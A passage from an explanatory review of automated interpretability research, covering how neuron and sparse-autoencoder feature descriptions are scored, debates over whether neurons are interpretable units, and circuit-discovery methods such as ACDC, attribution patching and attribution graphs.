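Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but failed with OpenAI's mixture of top and random excerpts. It detected the extra labels for 99.9% of real neurons with the random sample, compared with 60% with the mixture. In the 95% example above, the correlation between being flagged and being active is 0.90 on a balanced sample and 0.13 on ordinary text. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that oversampling the top excerpts explains Huang and colleagues' result, because it makes the simulation score behave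 like recall, which doesn't penalise false positives.

They also found a weakness in tests that generate new inputs from a description, like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and the PRISM researchers. If a neuron responds to texts about any cat but its description is "black cats", the generated texts will all be about black cats and will activate the neuron, so the test won't show that the description is too narrow.

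Randomly adding or removing labels only crudely imitates a bad description, but the results were almost the same when real broader categories replaced the random labels. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. In a separate comparison on neurons whose concept is known, such as a classifier's output neurons, correlation on a random sample was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones.

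### Functions with a known answer

Hidden neurons have no known correct descriptions to check against, so *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark of more than 2,000 artificial functions whose behaviour is known. Some perform arithmetic or change strings of letters. Others imitate neurons, for example by returning a high number for words about road transport. Some have exceptions; one, for example, gives a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

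An explainer model could run a function on inputs of its choice but couldn't see how it worked. It then described the function in words and, for functions on numbers and strings, also wrote code to reproduce it. The researchers graded the code by running it on test inputs. To grade the description, they gave it to another model along with three input-output examples, one from the real function and two from other functions. This second model had to pick the example from the real function, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

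GPT-4 was the best explainer, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often captured the general behaviour but missed exceptions. It also tended to start with simple words such as "apple" or "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to, say, *The New York Times*. Starting with a list of ten words, two of them relevant, raised its success rate on the imitation neurons from 56% to 89%.

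GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures don't indicate what current models can do, but the difference between the two ways of grading still matters. On the string functions, GPT-4's descriptions passed the multiple-choice test 82% of the time, while its code reproduced only 23% of the functions. Some of the difference may come from coding mistakes, but the multiple-choice test also accepts descriptions that leave out details. Detection has the same problem, since a judge can tell an active passage from a random one without a complete description.

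FIND's functions are also simpler than real neurons, and each has a short correct description. A method that does well on them might still fail on neurons that have no such description.

### Descriptions of an untrained network

A description can be accurate without showing that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. They described 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

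For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each incoming token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect when there is nothing to describe.

A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find features that respond to particular tokens. "The word 'bank'" may be a correct description of such a feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random versions most features at every depth depended on one or a few. Fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference because fuzzing measures whether a description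 is accurate, not whether the feature is part of a learned computation.

The scores separated trained models from random versions better when the models were small, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. In work on chess-playing models, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained versions than from the random ones. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models, but they recommend a random network as a routine baseline, because without one a high average score could merely reflect regularities in the text.

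### How much of a score comes from the test

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a simple rule could outscore language-model judges on many fuzzing tests without using the description. The tests came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of learned features. Its software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones, so the number of marks was nearly enough to tell them apart. For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, a rule given the number of marks in the inactive passages achieved a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the judges. A rule without that information scored 90.2% on another 500 features, where the judges scored 84.4%.

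The judges probably weren't using this shortcut. When Chen made the marks equally common in both kinds of passage, the accuracy of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. On a separate test without these cues, a model's predicted activations had a correlation of 0.33 with the real ones when it was given the correct description and 0.01 when it was given another feature's. So the descriptions contain real information, but a score of 84% is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description does better. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score.

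Scores for individual features also change when researchers repeat the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the text collection, the random choice of passages, the explainer model and the wording of the description. These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder, although researchers often use the scores to compare autoencoders. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study, was unreliable under every kind of change, even when only the wording of a description changed. Detection was the most stable overall.

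Average scores changed much less. With one model, mean detection scores on four text collections ranged from 0.655 to 0.688. But people who use the scores to choose features for steering or closer study rely on the ranking, not the average. When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the random choice of passages, the new top ten features by detection score overlapped with the old top ten about as much as chance would predict.

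## Whether to describe neurons or learned features

A unit that does ten unrelated things has no short, accurate description, so anyone who automates description has to choose suitable units first. After 2023 many researchers switched from describing neurons to describing the learned features of sparse autoencoders. In 2026 several studies argued that neurons are reasonable units after all, at least in current language models.

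### The case for learned features

Under superposition, many concepts contribute to a neuron's activation, so a description of one neuron can only list fragments of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried to separate the concepts in a very small language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

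A sparse autoencoder approximates x, the list of all 512 activations at one token, as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned direction of length 1, each f is the activation of the corresponding feature, and b is a constant. The autoencoder calculates the feature activations from x with one layer of weights and a ReLU, so none of them can be negative. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

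‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could use a separate feature for each neuron, with the same activations, at a penalty of 7λ. Or it could use a single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both options reproduce the activations exactly, but the single feature has a penalty of only 5λ. If this combination is common in the data, training will tend to produce a feature for it.

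Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. One feature was active on DNA sequences written as strings of A, C, G and T. Its activations correlated at 0.8 with a simple statistical test for DNA, and most of the disagreements the researchers inspected were DNA strings the test had missed. No neuron was equivalent to this feature. DNA made up only a tiny part of the texts that activated the most similar neuron, and it was absent from the top examples for the neuron with the largest weight in the feature's direction. A dictionary for a second model contained a nearly identical feature, with a correlation of 0.92, so the DNA feature was probably not an accident of one training run.

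To compare typical units, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating texts and the tokens the unit promoted. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

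This was one person's judgement of 162 units, and he was an author of the study. But an automated test gave a similar result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read a description of each unit and decided which tokens the unit promoted. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, while guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also made the human rating strict. They divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when people see only the examples that activate them most. Even the learned features fitted their explanations less well at lower activations.

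### What learned features cost

An autoencoder's objective always leaves some reconstruction error, even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. For the single feature in the example above, training minimises (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the feature's activation is 4.9 instead of 5.

Anything the dictionary has no feature for causes larger errors. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its MLP normally provides. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5%. But they warned that explaining the rest may take more and more features, so the 94.5% does not measure how close the dictionary is to a complete account.

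The size of the dictionary also determines which features there are to describe. With 512 features, the autoencoder learned a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096, it learned three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded its examples and found readable text. A larger dictionary can therefore reveal real distinctions, but no particular size is correct, and each new dictionary needs a new set of descriptions.

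Arora and colleagues list other drawbacks of learned features. In a problem known as absorption, a feature for a general concept unexpectedly fails to activate on some examples of it because a more specific feature activates instead. Following a model through training also takes extra computation to keep the dictionary of features up to date, whereas neurons are already part of the model.

It is unclear whether learned features are useful enough to outweigh these drawbacks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team's baseline, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's activations), worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A classifier that used one learned feature did much worse. Classifiers that used about 20 features did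 well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had evidently lost relevant information. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Probes suit harmful intent because people can name the concept in advance and label examples of it. Learned features should have more of an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, as with the base64 feature that responded to encoded text. Still, other studies are consistent with DeepMind's result. Arora and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform learned dictionaries.

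### Small circuits made of neurons

One argument for learned features was that they gave smaller circuits. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, a circuit made of neurons must include all of them, while a circuit made of features might need only one. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject, sometimes with other nouns between the subject and the verb.

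They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top ones as the circuit and fixed all the others at their average activations. The measure m is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. The circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, except that the first term is m with only the circuit ablated. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 0.4, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

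Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons during training. No similar pressure applies to the entries of the output vector.

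A better attribution method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. RelP needs only one backward pass because it treats parts of the network as linear around the current input. In a gated neuron, it treats Swish(z) as z times a fixed number. The neuron from the first section has a gate sum of 4, an input sum of 3 and an activation of 11.8. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives 11.8, so the total is 23.6, twice the activation. RelP halves the gradients at the multiplication, so each sum receives 5.9 and the total equals the activation.

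With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and according to the study's abstract, around 100 were needed to control the model's behaviour. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy, even though they could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an extra unit. Tests on two Gemma models supported the result.

A small circuit may still be hard to interpret, though. A hundred neurons could control verb agreement even if each had twenty other uses. Arora and colleagues' second task, the questions about state capitals, gives a better idea of how readable the neurons are. For the question about Dallas, the software found 257 neurons with high attributions. The researchers then picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the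 activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

The six groups match what Anthropic researchers had found in another model by using learned features, which is good evidence that neurons can reveal the same steps. But people chose these 23 neurons partly because they had readable descriptions, and the other 234 may be much harder to understand. Some of the 23 descriptions were also odd. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group had a description about words ending in "un".

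### Related growth instead of superposition

Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, he argues that he and many others misread the original evidence for superposition. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he now thinks InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues had looked for a shared feature and concluded there wasn't one.

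*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which information about cars spreads into a set of neurons for dogs. The researchers took this as an example of superposition, in which the network stores "car" in the dog neurons so that later neurons can recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1, having originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He kept the model's size and training data but added design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He now considers 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks save space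 through superposition, the smaller ones should have combined unrelated things instead.

This is a good test of the hypothesis, although it relies on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, people understood several newer vision models no better than the original InceptionV1. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is also hard to explain as a single broad concept, unless these texts share something nobody noticed.

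Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first learns one pattern, then extends it to neighbouring patterns, and then extends those in turn. In one language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" later came to include "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

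Bricken and colleagues had already shown in 2023, with a simple example, that polysemanticity can arise without superposition. Their model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even though a single neuron has no room for superposition.

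In this example, any pair of contexts would do equally well. But if the same token follows A and B, pairing them reduces the loss to ½ × ln 2 = 0.35, because the model predicts perfectly whenever the neuron is on. Pairing A with C leaves the loss at 0.69. Networks under pressure to share neurons could therefore group related things, as Cammarata describes. Where the concepts have nothing in common, the same pressure could produce arbitrary mixtures.

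A neuron pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. This is a large change from the median of 0 out of 14 in 2023, but the two results come from different models and raters and emphasise different activations.

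### What Goodfire measured

In November, Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, published measurements of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The team tested three ways neurons could be bad units. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might activate strongly on too wide a range of inputs to describe briefly, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict their activations.

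In the first experiment, the model's loss, or average prediction error, rose by 2.9% when the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts were ablated on each run. This means that on any one input, a small fraction of the activations has most of the effect on the model's predictions. It doesn't mean that 92.2% of neurons are dispensable, because a neuron that is weak on one input can be strong on the next. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

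Whether 2.9% is small depends on the purpose. In Shazeer's test, replacing SwiGLU neurons with ReLU neurons raised the loss by about 2.5%, and developers thought avoiding that increase justified a more complicated neuron. This comparison is rough because the models and texts differ. Severe damage on a few tokens could also account for the average increase. If the normal loss were 2, a 2.9% increase would be 0.058. If all of that fell on 1% of tokens, their loss would rise by 5.8 on average, making the correct token about 330 times less probable. Some tasks may suffer more than others, since Tigges and colleagues devote part of the paper to restoring the model's reasoning by keeping certain "double-negative" activations.

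To find out how many different computations a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each of its strong activations and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped similar cases into modes. Two texts on different topics can belong to one mode if the neuron does the same computation in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest usually had a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

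Agents, in this case AI models that run their own experiments, then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. The researchers gave these descriptions to a judge model and tested them in several ways:

- **Detection:** The judge decided whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions into the model repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
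- **Writing new text:** From the description, the judge wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is a share of the most damage that any simulation could have repaired in this setup, not of all the damage. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, the simulation would have repaired 0.73 × 0.008 = 0.0058, or 58% of the total. This is still a much harder test than detection, because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use, and a merely plausible description would probably not produce them.

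The detection result is weaker evidence because tests against random text are easy and can hide low precision. The passages written from descriptions show that the descriptions identify something that strongly activates the neuron, but they would not reveal a function that a description left out.

### How much depends on the choices

All of Goodfire's headline figures give most weight to strong activations. Bricken and colleagues avoided this weighting in 2023 because they expected it to make neurons look cleaner than they are. Tigges and colleagues defend it with their ablation experiment, which suggests that weak activations have little effect on the model's output. But many small contributions can add up, and Choi and colleagues showed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that a neuron can have a high attribution for an output without being strongly active.

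Counting weak activations also changes how many jobs a neuron seems to have. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. With a high threshold it has one job, and with a low one it has two or three. He thinks lowering the threshold mostly adds related things, not arbitrary ones. The method of setting the threshold matters too. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 20 but its 97th percentile is only 2. Counting everything above the 97th percentile includes activations of 3 and 4, but counting everything above half the maximum excludes them. Cammarata would rather follow each neuron's own range than apply one rule to all.

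Researchers also have to decide when two behaviors of a neuron count as one job. *NeuronScope* treats a neuron's strongly activating texts as a mixture of components with different meanings, so two groups of texts with different topics count separately. Tigges and colleagues would count them together if the same circuit handled both. Neither rule is wrong, but the second will usually give fewer jobs. Tigges and colleagues also describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes. Both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "-ado", and Colorado has tornadoes, so one rater might see the tornado mode as growing out of the Colorado one, while another might call it a second job.

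People are good at finding connections like this between any two things, as the annotators in the BERT study did for arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A fair test of Cammarata's "related" category would mix pairs of jobs from one neuron with pairs taken from two different neurons, and ask raters to judge how related each pair is without knowing which kind it is. If they judged the single-neuron pairs no more related than the others, "related growth" would be an interpretation that fits almost any pair of jobs.

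Cammarata calls his audits preliminary. When he looked more closely at some samples of neurons, which he describes as relatively small, and considered only strong activations, he found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. If a sample contained 100 neurons, a result of 97 would be consistent with a true share of about 91% to 99%. Even if only 3% of the roughly 917,000 poles in Llama-3.1-8B resisted explanation, that would be more than 27,000, and anyone looking for dangerous behaviour could not assume that these were unimportant.

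The choice of text may matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but asked which prompts and documents it used. People want interpretability partly to anticipate surprising behaviour in unusual situations, and a description that works on familiar text may fail there. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, strange tokens known to make models misbehave, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt. The concern is reasonable, since BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a different role in each dataset.

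### The objections to Cammarata's essay

The essay attracted far more attention than most interpretability research. According to *Media Monitor*, MIT Technology Review quoted one researcher who called it the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

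Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts doesn't oppose studying neurons, and gave feedback on a draft of Arora and colleagues' paper. His criticism that the essay was a hunch was stronger in October, before the November measurements replaced some of Cammarata's impressions with experiments. But the same company ran those experiments, and on a different model from the one behind the 90% estimate, so they don't confirm that figure.

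Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to say how thousands of them together produce a proof or a lie. Hilton's figure is also hard to check, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took a milder view, saying the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability.

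Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the findings were not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Arora and colleagues found that even their circuits for simple tasks contained too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they concluded that researchers need a principled way to group neurons.

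## Searching for groups of neurons that work together

Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 Small by patching one set of connections after another and interpreting the results. The interpretation was hard to automate, but much of the patching was routine, and in 2023 researchers began to automate it. Later methods replaced most of the patching experiments with gradient calculations and searched among learned features or neurons instead of attention heads. The newest methods also search for groups without requiring researchers to specify what the groups should do.

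### Deleting connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes three steps that researchers follow to find circuits by hand. They choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which units to consider, and run patching experiments until only the relevant connections are left. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

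ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. The algorithm works as follows:

1. A researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour and similar "corrupted" prompts that don't. For the task with Mary and John, the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names.
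2. The software runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every node's output.
3. Starting at the model's output and working backwards, it takes one edge and replaces what the edge carries with the stored value.
4. If the model's predictions barely change, the edge stays deleted. Otherwise the software restores it.
5. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

"Barely change" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the full model's next-token probabilities p and the reduced model's probabilities q, it is

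KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. Suppose the full model gives "is" 80% and "are" 20%. If a deletion makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. If it swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is 0.83. ACDC deletes an edge for good if this raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ. The threshold applies to each deletion separately, so many small losses can add up.

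One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. But their version connects every member of one group to every member of the next, and many of the missing edges may not matter.

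On the task with Mary and John, one run took eight minutes on an A100 and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It missed the negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name. A threshold about 14 times lower recovered them but also added many heads that weren't in the original circuit.

The results also depended on what replaced a deleted edge. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated edges in the known circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance. On the names task, it scored 0.87 with values from corrupted prompts and 0.54 with zeros. On two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run a known program, zeros gave a perfect score, while corrupted values gave 0.68 and 0.20. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to show which setting is right.

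Backup components cause a further problem. If two edges carry the same information, deleting the first changes nothing because the second is still there. With the first gone, the second looks essential, so the search keeps it. Which edge ends up in the finished circuit therefore depends on the order in which the search tests them.

### Estimating every deletion at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. If an edge carries e on the normal prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, its score is

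|(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e|

where L is the measure of the behaviour, such as a difference in logits. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit. Averaged over three tasks, this recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, although ACDC was ahead on one of them.

That is surprising, because the scores were poor estimates of the effects that ACDC measures directly. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large on average. Rough scores can still be good enough to separate a few important edges from thousands of unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues got better results by first using gradients to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

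Sometimes the gradient contains no information, as when L is the KL divergence. The KL divergence between a model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge scores zero. Researchers can use another measure or switch to integrated gradients, a remedy that *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes.

More often the gradient is informative but changes between the two activations. In the first section's example, a neuron's activation was 2 higher on one input than on another and the gradient was 0.3, for an attribution of 0.6. Suppose the gradient falls by 0.1 for each increase of 1 in the activation. It then falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the real effect is 0.4. The error is ½ × (−0.1) × 2² = −0.2, a third of the estimate.

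In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the layers after the neuron rather than to the neuron's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's own and almost unrelated to it. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. Correcting for the whole network's curvature takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Applying this correction in five small steps reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang suggest computing the curvature term first and correcting only the units where it is large relative to the estimate.

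Gradient methods have performed well in comparisons. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, supports using them to find circuits, although it casts doubt on using sparse autoencoders to locate known concepts. Gradient methods are also fast enough to search among hundreds of thousands of small units, whereas ACDC usually searched among whole attention heads and MLPs.

### Circuits made of learned features

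Attention heads and whole MLPs do many things at once, so a circuit made of them can be correct and still explain little. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits of learned features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and used gradients to estimate the effect of each feature and each connection between features. They also included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes, so that the circuit would show how much the features failed to capture.

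For verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison was unfair to neurons because, as Arora and colleagues later pointed out, many of the "neurons" were entries of output vectors. The feature circuits were not easy to read either. To get one small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues had to raise the threshold until 86 nodes were left, which accounted for only 21% of the performance.

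But the circuits were useful for repairing a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained one to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Its accuracy was 61.9% on a balanced set with men and women in both jobs, evidently because it relied on gender. They examined each of the 67 features in its circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after some retraining, without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. They couldn't do the same with neurons because they found almost none interpretable.

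In both cases people chose the behaviour to study. Marks and colleagues automated this choice too. Their software grouped passages from a large collection of text by how similar the model's activations or gradients were when it predicted the next token. It then found a circuit for each group, thousands in all. In one group, the model continued numbered series. The circuit combined features that pick up an earlier number, such as the 3 in "A3", with a feature for moving on to the next number. In another group, the model predicted "to", and the circuit revealed two separate mechanisms that were not apparent from the passages alone.

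These examples suggest that some of the groups reflect real computations, but most of the evaluation was qualitative. Marks and colleagues called evaluating the groups and their circuits an important open problem. The software also did not label the circuits, so someone would still have had to read thousands of them.

### Attribution graphs and the hours they take to read

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, focuses on tracing the circuit a model uses to produce one token on one prompt. It replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. A cross-layer transcoder's features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, which shortens the chains of features in a circuit.

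The replacement is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original in only half of the sampled cases, though the sample left out easy predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on that prompt. The outputs then match exactly, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

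edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If s has an activation of 5 and the weight is 0.4, the edge is 2. The edges into t add up to its input before the nonlinearity, so the graph accounts for all of that input except what comes through the error nodes.

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The software removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher labels the features and combines those with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

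For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that computed the approximate size of the sum and another that computed its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. So the graph correctly separated the two paths but did not predict every answer.

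It also doesn't show why an attention head attends to particular tokens, because the attention patterns are frozen. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that reading a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captures only a fraction of the computation. At two hours each, 1,000 graphs would take one person a working year to read. The difficulty is now reading graphs rather than producing them, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that generates them for popular open models.

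*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort the features in a graph into groups called supernodes, based on a description of each feature. This cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. The paper also compared GPT-5 mini's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a judge model could pick out texts that activated the group's features about 82% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 mini had made the group.

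Groups with a common topic score well on the test, and GPT-5 mini grouped the features by their descriptions without seeing how they were connected. It could therefore score well and still miss what a group does in the circuit. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Other systems use more information. *ADAG* (2026) describes groups by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they affect, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by their activity on a set of related prompts.

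Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another model choose ten, and found two of these interesting. In one, the model was about to write "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North". Features related to rivers were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

### Finding neurons that keep appearing together

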